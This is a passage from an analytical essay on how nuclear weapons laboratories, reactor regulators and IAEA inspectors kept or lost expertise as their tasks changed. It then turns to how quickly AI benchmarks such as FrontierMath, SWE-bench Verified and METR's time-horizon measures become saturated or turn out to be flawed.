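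No comparable count exists for today, but age limits how many can be left. A physicist who joined a laboratory at 27 in 1987, with five years of tests to learn from, would turn 66 in 2026. Current staff numbers help little in estimating how many remain. In *John Scott of Los Alamos National Laboratory Weighs In*, an interview from IGCC, a University of California research institute, the head of the Los Alamos design division says the division has a roster of 220. That is far more than thirty, but the division also assesses and certifies weapons, and the figure includes people whom the interviewees of 1990 would not have counted.

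Laura McNamara came to Los Alamos in 1997 as a doctoral student in anthropology and spent six years there observing and doing research. She had planned to study how the laboratory talked about diversity, but staff kept joking about her profession. One engineer asked whether anthropologists usually studied dinosaurs, then added that he was one himself. Another, whose office was full of souvenirs from twenty years of nuclear tests, asked her how to save a dying culture.

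McNamara explains that the end of testing affected many people besides the designers because a complicated test could occupy hundreds of staff, from physicists and machinists to drillers and crane operators. Preparations could take years, and nobody understood every part of a test. New staff joined one small group, took on more responsibility with each test, and learned how their part fitted with everyone else's. They all lost this way of learning when testing stopped. The physicists who built instruments to measure explosions had been one of the most powerful groups in the laboratory. By 2000 the average age of technical staff in their division was 49, and one group had lost most of its members to retirement since 1996.

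Testing had also decided who counted as an expert. A senior designer, whom McNamara calls Robert, pointed out that lawyers have a bar examination and doctors have medical boards, while weapons designers had only nuclear tests. "Now who certifies the experts," he asked, "and in the future, who will certify their replacements?" Younger designers might be excellent, but the laboratory would still lack its old way of finding out. It would have to accept the opinion of people whose own competence was judged by their predecessors.

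McNamara also gives a reason to discount some of the alarm. People whose work a new technology displaces tend to defend the value of what they know, and many of those who gave the strongest warnings had lost status when the laboratory moved from tests to simulation. She does not think this makes them wrong, but it adds to the concern that self-interest influenced the earlier interviews.

### Fogbank

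The best-known case of lost knowledge in the US weapons complex involved manufacturing. In March 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the refurbishment of the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The refurbishment needed a material code-named Fogbank, which the complex had made in the 1980s. According to GAO, NNSA no longer knew how to make it because the agency had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. GAO put the resulting cost overrun at $69 million and the delay at a year or more.

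The weapons complex lost the skill of making the material Fogbank because production stopped and the workers left. People often cite this as a consequence of the test moratorium, which is misleading. Workers can practise making a material without a nuclear explosion, so the skill could have been lost with testing still under way. The loss does support what MacKenzie and Spinardi heard about manufacturing, that specifications had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical product and workers learned to make up for this themselves. The loss was also limited, since the complex was able to relearn the process for a small sum compared with the cost of the stockpile.

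Fogbank is relevant to a proposal to maintain weapons without relying on designers' judgement. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, the physicist Ray Kidder argued in 1992 for ending tests and replacing ageing weapons with identical copies of designs that had already worked. The laboratories would then rarely need to judge whether a change mattered. Russia later adopted a similar approach. The United States chose instead to refurbish its weapons, which lets them drift from the tested designs, so scientists have to vouch that they still work.

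Kidder's plan would depend less on one kind of tacit knowledge but more on another, because a factory can make identical copies only if it can still make every old material in the old way. When suppliers close, safety rules ban a substance or a new batch differs slightly from old ones, somebody has to judge whether the copy is close enough. That would probably take less judgement than refurbishment, since the differences would be smaller.

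### Recordings, archives and apprentices

The laboratories anticipated the problem and began to act soon after testing ended. Los Alamos set up an archiving programme in the early 1990s and worked with companies such as IBM and Xerox on scanning and retrieving documents. Livermore began a project in 1993 to preserve knowledge at risk of disappearing. A year later this grew into a group with members from across the US weapons complex and from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, brought veterans together and filmed them discussing their past projects, then transcribed and indexed the recordings so that later engineers could search them.

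Other programmes taught people directly. In the late 1990s senior and mid-career designers at Los Alamos founded TITANS, a two-year classified course for new designers, who had to write a thesis and defend it before senior colleagues. Sandia created an internship in which about a dozen junior engineers spent a year learning how its work connected the laboratories with the military. From 2001 the course counted towards a master's degree at a local university.

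Individuals also did this work on their own. McNamara watched a retired scientist write notes on data from a 1980s test. Many things could have affected the quality of the measurements, and he doubted that anyone without test experience would know to allow for them. "This is all in my head," he told her. Another veteran wanted to record how the last tests of 1992 had been organised, in case a president ever ordered the laboratory to resume testing.

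Practice on real designs proved politically difficult. In 1998 the press learned that Sandia engineers planned a flight test of a guidance system for a nuclear bomb. Managers said the project was an exercise to maintain engineers' skills. Critics said it was a way around the restrictions Congress had placed on weapons design, and Sandia cancelled it. Outsiders cannot easily tell an exercise that preserves design skills from a project to design a weapon, since a convincing exercise has to resemble the real work. Archiving weapons knowledge digitally raised a similar difficulty. In 1999 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned that a complete, searchable database of this knowledge would be the most attractive target for nuclear spies ever created, and nobody built it.

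Some people would not have wanted these programmes to succeed. Supporters of a test ban had argued since the 1950s that it would slow the arms race by weakening each side's ability to develop new weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. Whether losing expertise is a failure depends on what people want from the institution. It has to keep enough expertise to look after existing weapons, but not everyone agrees that this requires the full ability to design and test new ones.

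### Why an archive may not hold the knowledge

McNamara doubts that the recordings and archives could have worked even with proper funding. They were based on the idea that knowledge is a commodity, something an interviewer can draw out of one person and store until another needs it. In her view, knowledge arises when people work together on a problem. The people preparing a nuclear test understood a drawing made for it because they knew what it left out and whom to ask. Once the test is over and they have gone, most of what made the drawing useful is lost. A later engineer can still read it, perhaps to find out how someone collected a set of data, but has to work out again what it implies.

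If she is right, the laboratories should worry less about capturing what the old designers knew and more about giving new ones real work to do together. Simulation, experiments and the yearly assessment of the stockpile all provide such work, and they have produced skills the old designers did not have. McNamara thinks TITANS worked for a similar reason. Senior designers taught physics but also told stories about embarrassing failures and seemingly intractable problems that somebody had solved, and the newcomers learned how people in their trade decide what to do. One young physicist, who worked every day with two of the laboratory's most respected designers, told her he was "learning the lore".

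The objection is mostly persuasive, unless it means that records hardly matter. GAO named the lack of records as one of two reasons why the complex could not make Fogbank. Better records would not have replaced the missing workers, but they would presumably have shortened the search. The Soviet programme had excellent documents and still had to repeat the experiments, but it did not need to pursue as many approaches at once as the Americans had. Records seem to make relearning easier without making it unnecessary. They are also most useful while some of the people who wrote them can still explain them, which is an argument for doing the work early.

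### What the auditors found

In 1999, the Chiles Commission criticised the Department of Energy for having no comprehensive plan to manage knowledge or replace its experts. McNamara found much the same seven years later. Staff gave individual programmes plenty of support, but the leaders of the three laboratories had not committed to capturing and passing on what their people knew. Her main explanation is that the laboratories had weapons to maintain, and most of her colleagues cared more about the current stockpile than about knowledge they might need later. An institution can easily postpone this kind of work because the consequences fall on later staff.

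GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (July 2026) found that NNSA had begun to examine its needs for scientific and technical staff but had not finished.

Auditors have recently paid more attention to NNSA's own employees. Defense Daily reported that, according to a GAO report of 15 October 2026, the agency's federal staff fell from 1,991 in the first quarter of fiscal year 2025 to 1,755 in the second quarter of fiscal year 2026. This was a drop of nearly 12 per cent while the agency's workload was the highest since the Cold War. GAO had already warned that the agency was understaffed. According to FedManager's *NNSA Must Budget for More Staff*, an earlier audit found that the agency's planned budget requests up to fiscal year 2026 fell about 200 positions short of what a 2020 study had recommended.

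These figures do not show that the country is losing weapons designers, because they count federal staff, who manage and supervise the weapons complex. The scientists who assess warheads work for the contractors who run laboratories such as Los Alamos. According to FedManager, about 1,800 federal staff supervise a workforce of more than 55,000, or roughly one for every thirty people. Federal staffing has been cut, but the laboratory workforce has grown since its low point in the 1990s.

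The federal cut still matters because it affects a different kind of expertise. A supervisor has to know enough to tell when a contractor's plan is unrealistic or its reassurances are poorly supported. In the Fogbank case, GAO's criticism was partly of how the agency had managed a risk it knew about. If fewer supervisors have to follow more projects, the agency depends more on what the laboratories tell it. Government institutes that oversee AI companies are more like these federal staff than like the designers.

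### The stockpile is still certified

The main evidence against the gloomier predictions is that the system has kept working by its own standards. The laboratories have assessed the stockpile every year since the mid-1990s, and no assessment has led a president to order a nuclear test. In 2006, almost fourteen years into the moratorium, McNamara judged the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy" given the departures and the ageing of the weapons. She noted that nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the deterrent, and that Los Alamos was recruiting more new people than one might expect of a laboratory that neither designed nor tested weapons. Her paper was issued by Sandia, itself a weapons laboratory, but she had also recorded the older generation's doubts at length.

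Designers have become more confident. The Institute for Advanced Study article describes a later visit to Livermore, where designers had great confidence in the reliability of the stockpile. Some of that confidence comes from resources the laboratories lacked in 1958, including far better computers and experiments designed to check the programs piece by piece.

But the yearly certificate is weaker evidence of expertise than it looks, because the people who sign it are the ones whose competence is in question. A laboratory that had lost its judgement might sign just as readily. In 1961 a test exposed the mistake. Since 1992 the laboratories have had inspections, experiments and rival teams, which can catch errors, but no nuclear explosions. The record does rule out the worst outcome, in which experts disagree so badly or know so little that they cannot reach a verdict. It is also consistent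 with a modest loss of expertise, in which the programme has made up for some of what the old designers knew and no question has yet come up that only they could have answered.

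## Has nuclear knowledge really stood still?

The claim that nuclear custodians guard a mostly fixed technology is about warheads, reactors and the plants that make their fuel. Custodians may need new knowledge about these objects even when they stay the same. A warhead that has been stored for forty years raises questions that nobody asked when it was new, and a regulator that has only ever licensed one type of reactor may receive an application for another.

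### Inspecting weapons as they age

MacKenzie and Spinardi focused on the designers' judgement, so they saw the end of design and testing as putting the whole body of expertise at risk. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist who has worked at Los Alamos, replied that designers hold only part of the knowledge. The rest belongs to people in many other specialties, some of which shrink while others grow as the work changes. On this view, knowledge of nuclear weapons has changed form since 1992 rather than simply being lost.

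His example is the inspection of ageing weapons, a specialty at Los Alamos that grew after testing stopped and developed new skills.

The history of the stockpile suggests why. In a chapter of Roberts's (2025) collection on the weapons complex, *From Stewardship to Transformation*, Los Alamos director Thom Mason puts the average service life of weapon systems no longer in the stockpile at less than 15 years. Ageing caused trouble even then, as the surprise after the first moratorium showed, but the military usually replaced a weapon before it grew very old. Expertise on thirty-year-old warheads could not develop until some warheads had reached that age.

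Sims's reply works well against the idea that expertise as a whole has declined, but less well against the narrower prediction that the laboratories would lose the ability to design weapons, because people who know how weapons age cannot replace a retired designer. The growth of a specialty also shows effort rather than skill, since a laboratory might put more people on a problem because it understands the problem badly. Still, MacKenzie and Spinardi could be right that design ability is being lost while Sims is right that the laboratory's overall expertise is not in decline. A custodian that no longer designs weapons may need to know how they age more than how to design them.

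### What the laboratories learned without tests

*Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025) makes the most detailed recent case that understanding of nuclear weapons has grown. George Miller designed weapons at Livermore in the 1970s, helped to create the stewardship programme and became the laboratory's director in 2006. The paper responds to Mark Schneider, an advocate of renewed testing, who had argued that US weapons must have become less reliable after more than thirty years without tests.

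Miller's first point is that the laboratories' questions have changed. Until very late in the testing era, the most serious question was whether a new concept, or a large departure from an old one, would work at all. Since then the laboratories have mostly asked how ageing affects weapons that earlier tests covered, and whether small changes made during refurbishment matter. He adds that they are now starting to consider designs that differ in some details from anything tested but stay within a well-tested range. These designs raise questions between the other two kinds, so the problems have changed at least twice in one career.

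He also thinks people misremember what tests did. Engineers almost never tested a stockpiled weapon in the way the military meant to use it, and there were never enough tests to measure reliability statistically. A test showed roughly how well a weapon had performed but rarely why. Experts had to work out the reasons from calculations and other experiments, then decide how far the result applied to the weapons in service. In his words, "Nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests". If so, the break in 1992 was smaller than it seems, because assessments relied on expert judgement both before and after. But this makes it more important to know how the laboratories now train that judgement without the tests that used to train it.

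Miller reports the largest gains in the computer programs. In the testing era, designers sometimes had to adjust a program differently to match different tests of closely related designs. Miller says they can now check a program against all the tests of a broad class of warheads at once, often without significant adjustment. Models based on measurements have replaced some of the adjustable numbers. He acknowledges that no single approach can yet reproduce the results of every US test.

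Since the 1960s, when Livermore developed its first two-dimensional simulations, comparisons with real tests had seemed to show energy going missing from the simulations, in violation of the law of conservation of energy. While testing continued, designers could adjust for the discrepancy and check their adjustments against the next test. After testing stopped in 1992, they could no longer do this and had to find the cause. Miller credits the solution to better theory, better simulation and new experiments. The halt therefore gave the laboratories a reason to understand a problem they had worked around for decades.

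Their tools changed quickly as well. Miller says that supercomputers became about ten million times more powerful over thirty years, doubling roughly every fifteen months. Gusterson says the third generation of designers faced new problems, including how to convert two-dimensional programs written for older Cray supercomputers into three-dimensional ones for machines that split a calculation among many processors. Somebody who knew the old programs perfectly in 1992 and learned nothing afterwards would be of limited use today, even though people use this field as the example of one where expertise stays fixed.

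The best public evidence of new learning comes from fusion. In December 2022, scientists at Livermore's National Ignition Facility, which uses lasers to compress capsules of fuel, achieved ignition for the first time. Miller says that the National Academy of Sciences had called success likely in 1997 but privately rated the chances at 50 per cent. The experiments fell short for more than a decade before they worked. This helps preserve expertise, because a fusion experiment, unlike a warhead's yearly certificate, can prove scientists' predictions wrong. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, argues in Roberts that staff need such contact with difficult data to test their judgement and keep their scientific humility. The facility also attracts able recruits who might not otherwise consider weapons work.

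Ignition shows that the laboratory can still correct its mistakes on a related problem when it can test its predictions by experiment, but not that the same people judge warheads well.

Miller's account warrants some caution because he is defending a programme he helped to build, and he says most of its successes remain classified, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. In his favour, he once held the opposite view. In March 1992 he told a congressional panel that it would be imprudent to accept tighter limits on testing until the laboratories found ways to prevent the erosion of expertise and judgement, and he now thinks they have found them.

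He does say that the skills for making major changes to a weapon have atrophied, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would have expected. He also names overconfidence as the main risk for the laboratories, and asks whether the people making the judgements understand what they don't know. He thinks a few demonstration tests would not help, because they would probably succeed and make everyone more confident. Only a programme with difficult new designs and real failures would teach humility, and he considers that neither necessary nor worthwhile. So on his account, a halt to testing can deepen people's knowledge of existing weapons, but it also weakens their ability to build different ones and gives them fewer chances to discover their mistakes.

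### The arsenal stood still because governments wanted it to

Warheads changed faster during the Cold War than they do now. According to Mason's chapter, the weapons complex introduced an average of two new systems a year between 1950 and 1989, and took about three years to go from the start of full-scale engineering to the first finished weapon. A programme to extend the life of an existing warhead now takes 10 to 12 years, although Mason warns that the comparison isn't like for like because the complex has shrunk so much.

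| | Cold War | Since |
|---|---|---|
| US stockpile | Peak of 31,255 warheads | 3,748 warheads in 2023 |
| New systems | About two a year, 1950–1989 | Mostly refurbishment of older designs |
| Typical project | About 3 years from full-scale engineering to first production | 10–12 years for a life extension |

The technology became fixed when governments stopped asking for anything new. Mason writes that after the Cold War the goal was a static arsenal and a static weapons complex, so few people saw slowness as a disadvantage. The contrast between fixed nuclear expertise and fast-changing AI expertise therefore compares AI with nuclear weapons in an unusual period. In 1960, warheads were changing quickly, and the people responsible for them kept up without much difficulty because their own laboratories were making the changes and didn't need to ask anyone else for access to the newest design.

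That period may be ending. Roberts writes in his summary that "Stockpile stewardship has given way to stockpile transformation", meaning that the complex is moving from preserving old weapons towards designing and producing new ones at a useful speed. Budil reports that the complex has restarted production of plutonium pits, a central component of warheads, though still much too slowly. She wants regular small updates instead of one large replacement every few decades, partly so that production lines do not sit idle long enough for workers to lose their skills. Such updates would preserve skills by making the technology less fixed.

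The laboratory directors contributing to the collection have a reason to describe the old approach as inadequate, since their laboratories would receive much of the money for transformation. But their history of the Cold War does not depend on that interest, and it shows that a custodian can lose skills because its technology changes too little.

### A reactor regulator meets unfamiliar designs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is more like an AI overseer than the weapons laboratories are, because it judges machines that other people design. For most of its history, those machines were much alike. Nearly all US power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. According to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023), their basic design dates from the early days of reactor operation, although engineers have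 improved it a great deal since.

The commission wrote its detailed rules for water-cooled reactors. Companies now propose "advanced" reactors, many of which use a different coolant, such as molten salt or liquid metal. A rule about what happens when a pipe of pressurised water breaks may be irrelevant to a reactor that has no such pipe. The National Academies warn that existing requirements may be inappropriate for such designs or not apply to them, and that some of the designs raise new regulatory questions. The staff's knowledge is limited in the same way, because they learned to judge safety by reviewing one family of reactors.

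The NRC had warning of the change. Years before the current wave of applications, its staff wrote in a report to Congress that the features of advanced reactors had evolved over decades and would continue to evolve. In 2015 officials told GAO that they did not expect any applications for such reactors for at least five years. Congress then passed the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, directing the commission to prepare. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a group that promotes advanced reactors, the commission would adapt its existing licensing process to the new designs in the short term. In the longer term, it would write a new set of rules, known as Part 53, that did not assume any particular technology.

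Rules that don't assume a particular technology are harder to apply than they sound. To enforce a rule that specifies a type of pump, an inspector only has to recognise the pump. Enforcing a rule that requires a low risk of releasing radiation takes more knowledge of the design, because the inspector has to judge the applicant's argument that the risk is low. So regulators who write longer-lasting rules may need staff with more expertise. AI rules that set general goals to avoid going out of date would probably involve the same trade-off.

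In January 2022 the NRC staff also sent the commissioners a final rule on emergency planning for small modular reactors and other new technologies, according to the agency's list of that year's work. They were holding discussions with developers before any formal application and expected more in 2023. These talks help developers avoid mistakes and give reviewers time to learn about a design before the official review begins. In December 2023 the commission approved construction of Hermes, a salt-cooled test reactor in Tennessee, which shows that a staff trained on water-cooled reactors could reach a decision about another kind.

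Staffing was harder than rule-writing. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2023), the commission had trouble hiring and keeping the staff it needed to license advanced reactors. It offered incentives for hard-to-fill posts but had not checked whether the incentives prevented staffing gaps. It had also reorganised its licensing offices and set up dedicated teams so that the same people would stay with an application from beginning to end. This continuity matters because a reviewer who leaves halfway takes away months of learning about an unfamiliar design. It would have mattered less when every reviewer already knew the basic reactor design and a replacement could pick up the file.

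According to the American Nuclear Society's summary, GAO advised the commission to set benchmarks for judging whether its recruitment and retention measures worked. It also asked the commission to clarify when developers should consult its independent advisory committee on reactor safety. The commission wrote in July 2023 that it generally agreed with the draft report. Eight years earlier, officials had predicted that the first applications were at least five years away. Even with that much notice, a well-established regulator had difficulty assembling the staff, which is a discouraging precedent for institutions that get only months' notice.

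But the commission had an advantage. A company may not build or run a power reactor in the United States without its license. Reviews of large light-water reactors often took five years or more, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance objects that such delays could prevent the new designs from being useful. That complaint is reasonable from a developer's point of view, but reviewers also learn during the delay, and the commission can take that time because the law makes the applicant wait. A regulator without that power has to learn about a product while people are already using it.

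### Inspectors after Iraq

Safeguards inspectors from the IAEA have had to change their methods because of new technology and because a government deceived them.

The technology was the gas centrifuge. Most reactors need enriched uranium, which contains a larger share of one scarce form of the element than natural uranium does. The plants that enrich it can also make material for weapons. Early enrichment plants were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. Centrifuge plants are much smaller and use far less, so they are easier to hide, and operators can reconfigure them more quickly. Inspectors who had learned to watch the older plants could not simply apply the same routine to centrifuge plants.

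Access was also a problem. The companies and governments that owned centrifuges did not want inspectors to see exactly how the machines worked, to protect commercial secrets and avoid spreading the technology. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuges worked out a compromise with the IAEA and its European counterpart through the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Inspectors could enter the halls where the machines ran at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year. They had to learn how much they could conclude from a restricted view. Testers of AI models face much the same problem when a developer lets them use a model but not examine its inner workings.

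Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors had visited its declared nuclear sites for years without reporting any missing material. In 1991, after the Gulf War, teams with far greater powers found a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Iraq was using centrifuges, but also an electromagnetic method that the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Few people had been looking for it. The case deserves more attention in discussions of fast-changing technology, because the inspectors missed an old method that experts had stopped taking seriously. Overseers who always follow the newest methods may forget that someone less concerned about cost can still use abandoned ones.

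The discovery showed a flaw in how inspectors defined their task. Under the standard agreements, a state declared its nuclear material and inspectors checked that all of it was still there. They were good at this, but even perfect checks could miss a second programme that the state had never declared. The IAEA spent the following years developing ways to look for undeclared work. In 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can choose to add to the standard one. States that adopt it must report on much more of their nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and let inspectors visit more places at short notice.

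The inspectors' expertise changed with the task. Auditing an inventory takes careful measurement and bookkeeping. To find something hidden, inspectors also had to analyse traces of uranium wiped from surfaces, read satellite images and notice when a country's purchases did not fit its stated plans. Inspectors still need the old skills to count declared material. But although the physics of uranium had not changed since 1990, an inspector with only those skills had become much less able to answer the question governments now cared about most.

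*How dawn turned into dusk* (2024), a study of primary sources in several languages, finds *nuclear learning*, the usual idea that events taught the inspectors their lesson, an unsatisfactory explanation. In the early 1990s, policymakers treated Iraq's hidden programme as a sign of future dangers. They treated the break-up of the Soviet Union, a state with nuclear weapons, as unlikely to be repeated or not much of a worry. Either event could have set the agenda. If the study is right, custodians' questions change partly because people choose which surprise to regard as typical, so a custodian can be expert in the wrong question.

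### Custodians who no longer set the pace

Until recently, the weapons laboratories strongly influenced how fast their own tools improved. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said at an Amazon Web Services conference on 30 June 2026 that its simulations of nuclear explosions had made the agency the leading customer for high-performance computing for thirty years. But with AI, he said, "the U.S. government can no longer set the pace". According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026), he added that the government could no longer take five to seven years to buy equipment. In GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*, he calls all federal spending on AI "a rounding error" compared with what companies spend.

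Williams was speaking to cloud customers on the day his agency announced its first cloud system approved for this type of classified data, and he unsurprisingly concluded that agencies should buy commercial cloud services. Even so, an agency that builds its own isolated system may find it out of date by the time it is finished. For most of their history, the laboratories could expect secret work to be ahead of commercial work, but they can't expect that in AI.

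The effect on warheads themselves has been modest so far. Budil describes early efforts to use AI to search the laboratories' archives, which might give new employees something like a "digital expert" to learn from. She also says that designs are still recorded mostly on paper and that passing on tacit knowledge requires mentoring. McNamara's doubts about archives apply here too, since a program that retrieves an old drawing may not be able to supply what its makers left out.

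In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams describes Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. A team produced it with AI and 3D printing, in a seventh of the usual time and at a fifteenth of the usual cost by NNSA's own figures. But the vehicle is a demonstration that contains no warhead, and Williams says that developing a thermonuclear warhead still takes years.

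The premise that nuclear custodians guard a fixed technology therefore holds for warheads since 1992 and for the light-water reactors that most of the NRC's staff know best, but not for the custodians' tools, the ways governments might evade oversight, or the questions custodians have to answer. Nuclear institutions have dealt with obsolescence, sometimes well, and their record is more useful to AI overseers than the simple contrast between fixed and fast-changing expertise suggests. But the objects and rules that nuclear custodians work with have usually changed over years or decades, whereas AI systems change every few months. Nuclear custodians could also often delay change until they were ready. The NRC could keep an applicant waiting, and the laboratories decided when to replace a simulation program. Where custodians lacked that control, as the inspectors did in Iraq, they learned what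 they had missed only after a war.

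## How fast does knowledge about AI systems go out of date?

The time a test stays useful shows roughly how fast the most explicit part of an AI overseer's knowledge becomes obsolete. Each test has a launch date, and most eventually stop distinguishing strong models from one another, because the best models score too high or evaluators trust the scores too little. These dates are easier to establish than the day an evaluator's understanding of AI models stops being accurate, which nobody records.

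### How long three tests lasted

FrontierMath Tier 4, a test run by the research group Epoch AI, measures whether a model can solve unpublished, research-level mathematics problems. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and a program checks the answers. A single problem can take an expert weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI released the set in July 2025. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 6.3 per cent of the problems, and most other leading models solved none, as Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*.

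The record on this FrontierMath tier rose to 13 per cent with GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* then reported 38 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The tier had lasted fourteen months, and for most of that time it looked far too hard to saturate.

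Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 12 of the test's 50 problems and removed another 7. By then, evaluators had been comparing models for almost a year on a test in which more than a third of the problems were faulty.

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can repair real software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a fault reported in one of twelve open-source projects. The model gets the report and the unrepaired code, and it succeeds if its version of the code passes automatic checks that it cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers removed bad problems from an older version. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) urged developers to stop reporting scores on it.

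The best score on a test of 500 software problems had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models had stopped improving or the test was at fault. Its engineers examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems. Some checks rejected any repair that did not use a particular function name, although the problem description never mentioned that name. A programmer who solved every fair problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 per cent, and the best models were already close to that. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory, so a higher score might only mean that a model had seen more of the answers in training.

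Evaluators had outgrown the test, but they had also misjudged it. Epoch had estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were faulty, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed". METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers of some of the original projects to review solutions, and they would not have accepted many that had passed. These faults had been there since 2024. AI tests are therefore short-lived partly because evaluators discover that something they believed had never been quite true, and not only because their knowledge goes out of date.

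METR's test measures the length of the tasks a model can do. METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a horizon of two hours refers to work that would take a capable newcomer to the project two hours. The model usually finishes much sooner. A horizon applies only to tasks like those in the test, most of which involve software. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by sight.

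*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Fourteen weeks later it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, METR has too few failures to work out where the curve falls. Errors in the human timings add to the uncertainty. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them could lower the horizons of the best models by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 per cent.

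| Test | Launch | Earlier best result | Last best result | Limit reached | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 6.3% at launch | 97.6% | September 2026 | 14 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 74.9% in mid-2025 | 80.9% | February 2026 | 18 months |
| METR's task collection | March 2025 | About 110 minutes | Too long to measure above 16 hours | May 2026 | 14 months, with one enlargement |

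Evaluators have replaced all three. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, just over six months after its warning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new collection has much longer, more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, doubling the length of the longest tasks keeps the test useful for less than four more months. Each doubling also costs more, because a person has to complete the longer tasks to time them, unless METR settles for an estimate.

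Epoch has turned to unsolved problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must write a proof that a computer can verify, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent on a budget of $300 a problem. There is no answer key that could contain mistakes or leak into a model's training data. The test may not last longer, however, since Tier 4 also began with single-digit scores.

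### A trend that needed revising after three months

Estimates of how fast AI is improving can themselves go out of date within months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a method like METR's to track how well models find and exploit weaknesses in small computer systems. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government published that December. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a revised estimate, made in February 2026, of 4.7 months. Over a year, the older figure implies almost a threefold increase and the newer one almost a sixfold increase. By May two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend.

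AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, but a minister who hears that an ability is doubling every eight months will naturally plan on that basis. Anyone who relied on that figure was using an outdated number within three months, although the direction was right.

Some of the revision may reflect how analysts choose their data. AISI's figure of 4.7 months starts in late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which found a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months counting from 2024. Moving the starting point changed the estimate by about as much as AISI's revision did. AISI checked whether its result depended on any single model, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever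 one was left out. The estimate was therefore fairly solid for the models that existed in February, but it did not fit the next two.

AISI was also running out of difficult tasks. The longest in this collection takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI had limited how much text the model could process. Without the limit, AISI says, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a horizon. In a separate exercise that simulated attacks on small company networks, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved a scenario that no model had solved before, so an evaluator's knowledge of a model can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

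The pace may be increasing. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. It also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gains. If the estimate is roughly right, the next tests will probably not last the fourteen months that earlier ones did.

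Other overseers can learn only a limited amount from that assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Evaluators elsewhere cannot read that evidence, and what METR's evaluators learned from it will go out of date as quickly as other knowledge about AI systems.

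### Checks that depend on how today's models work

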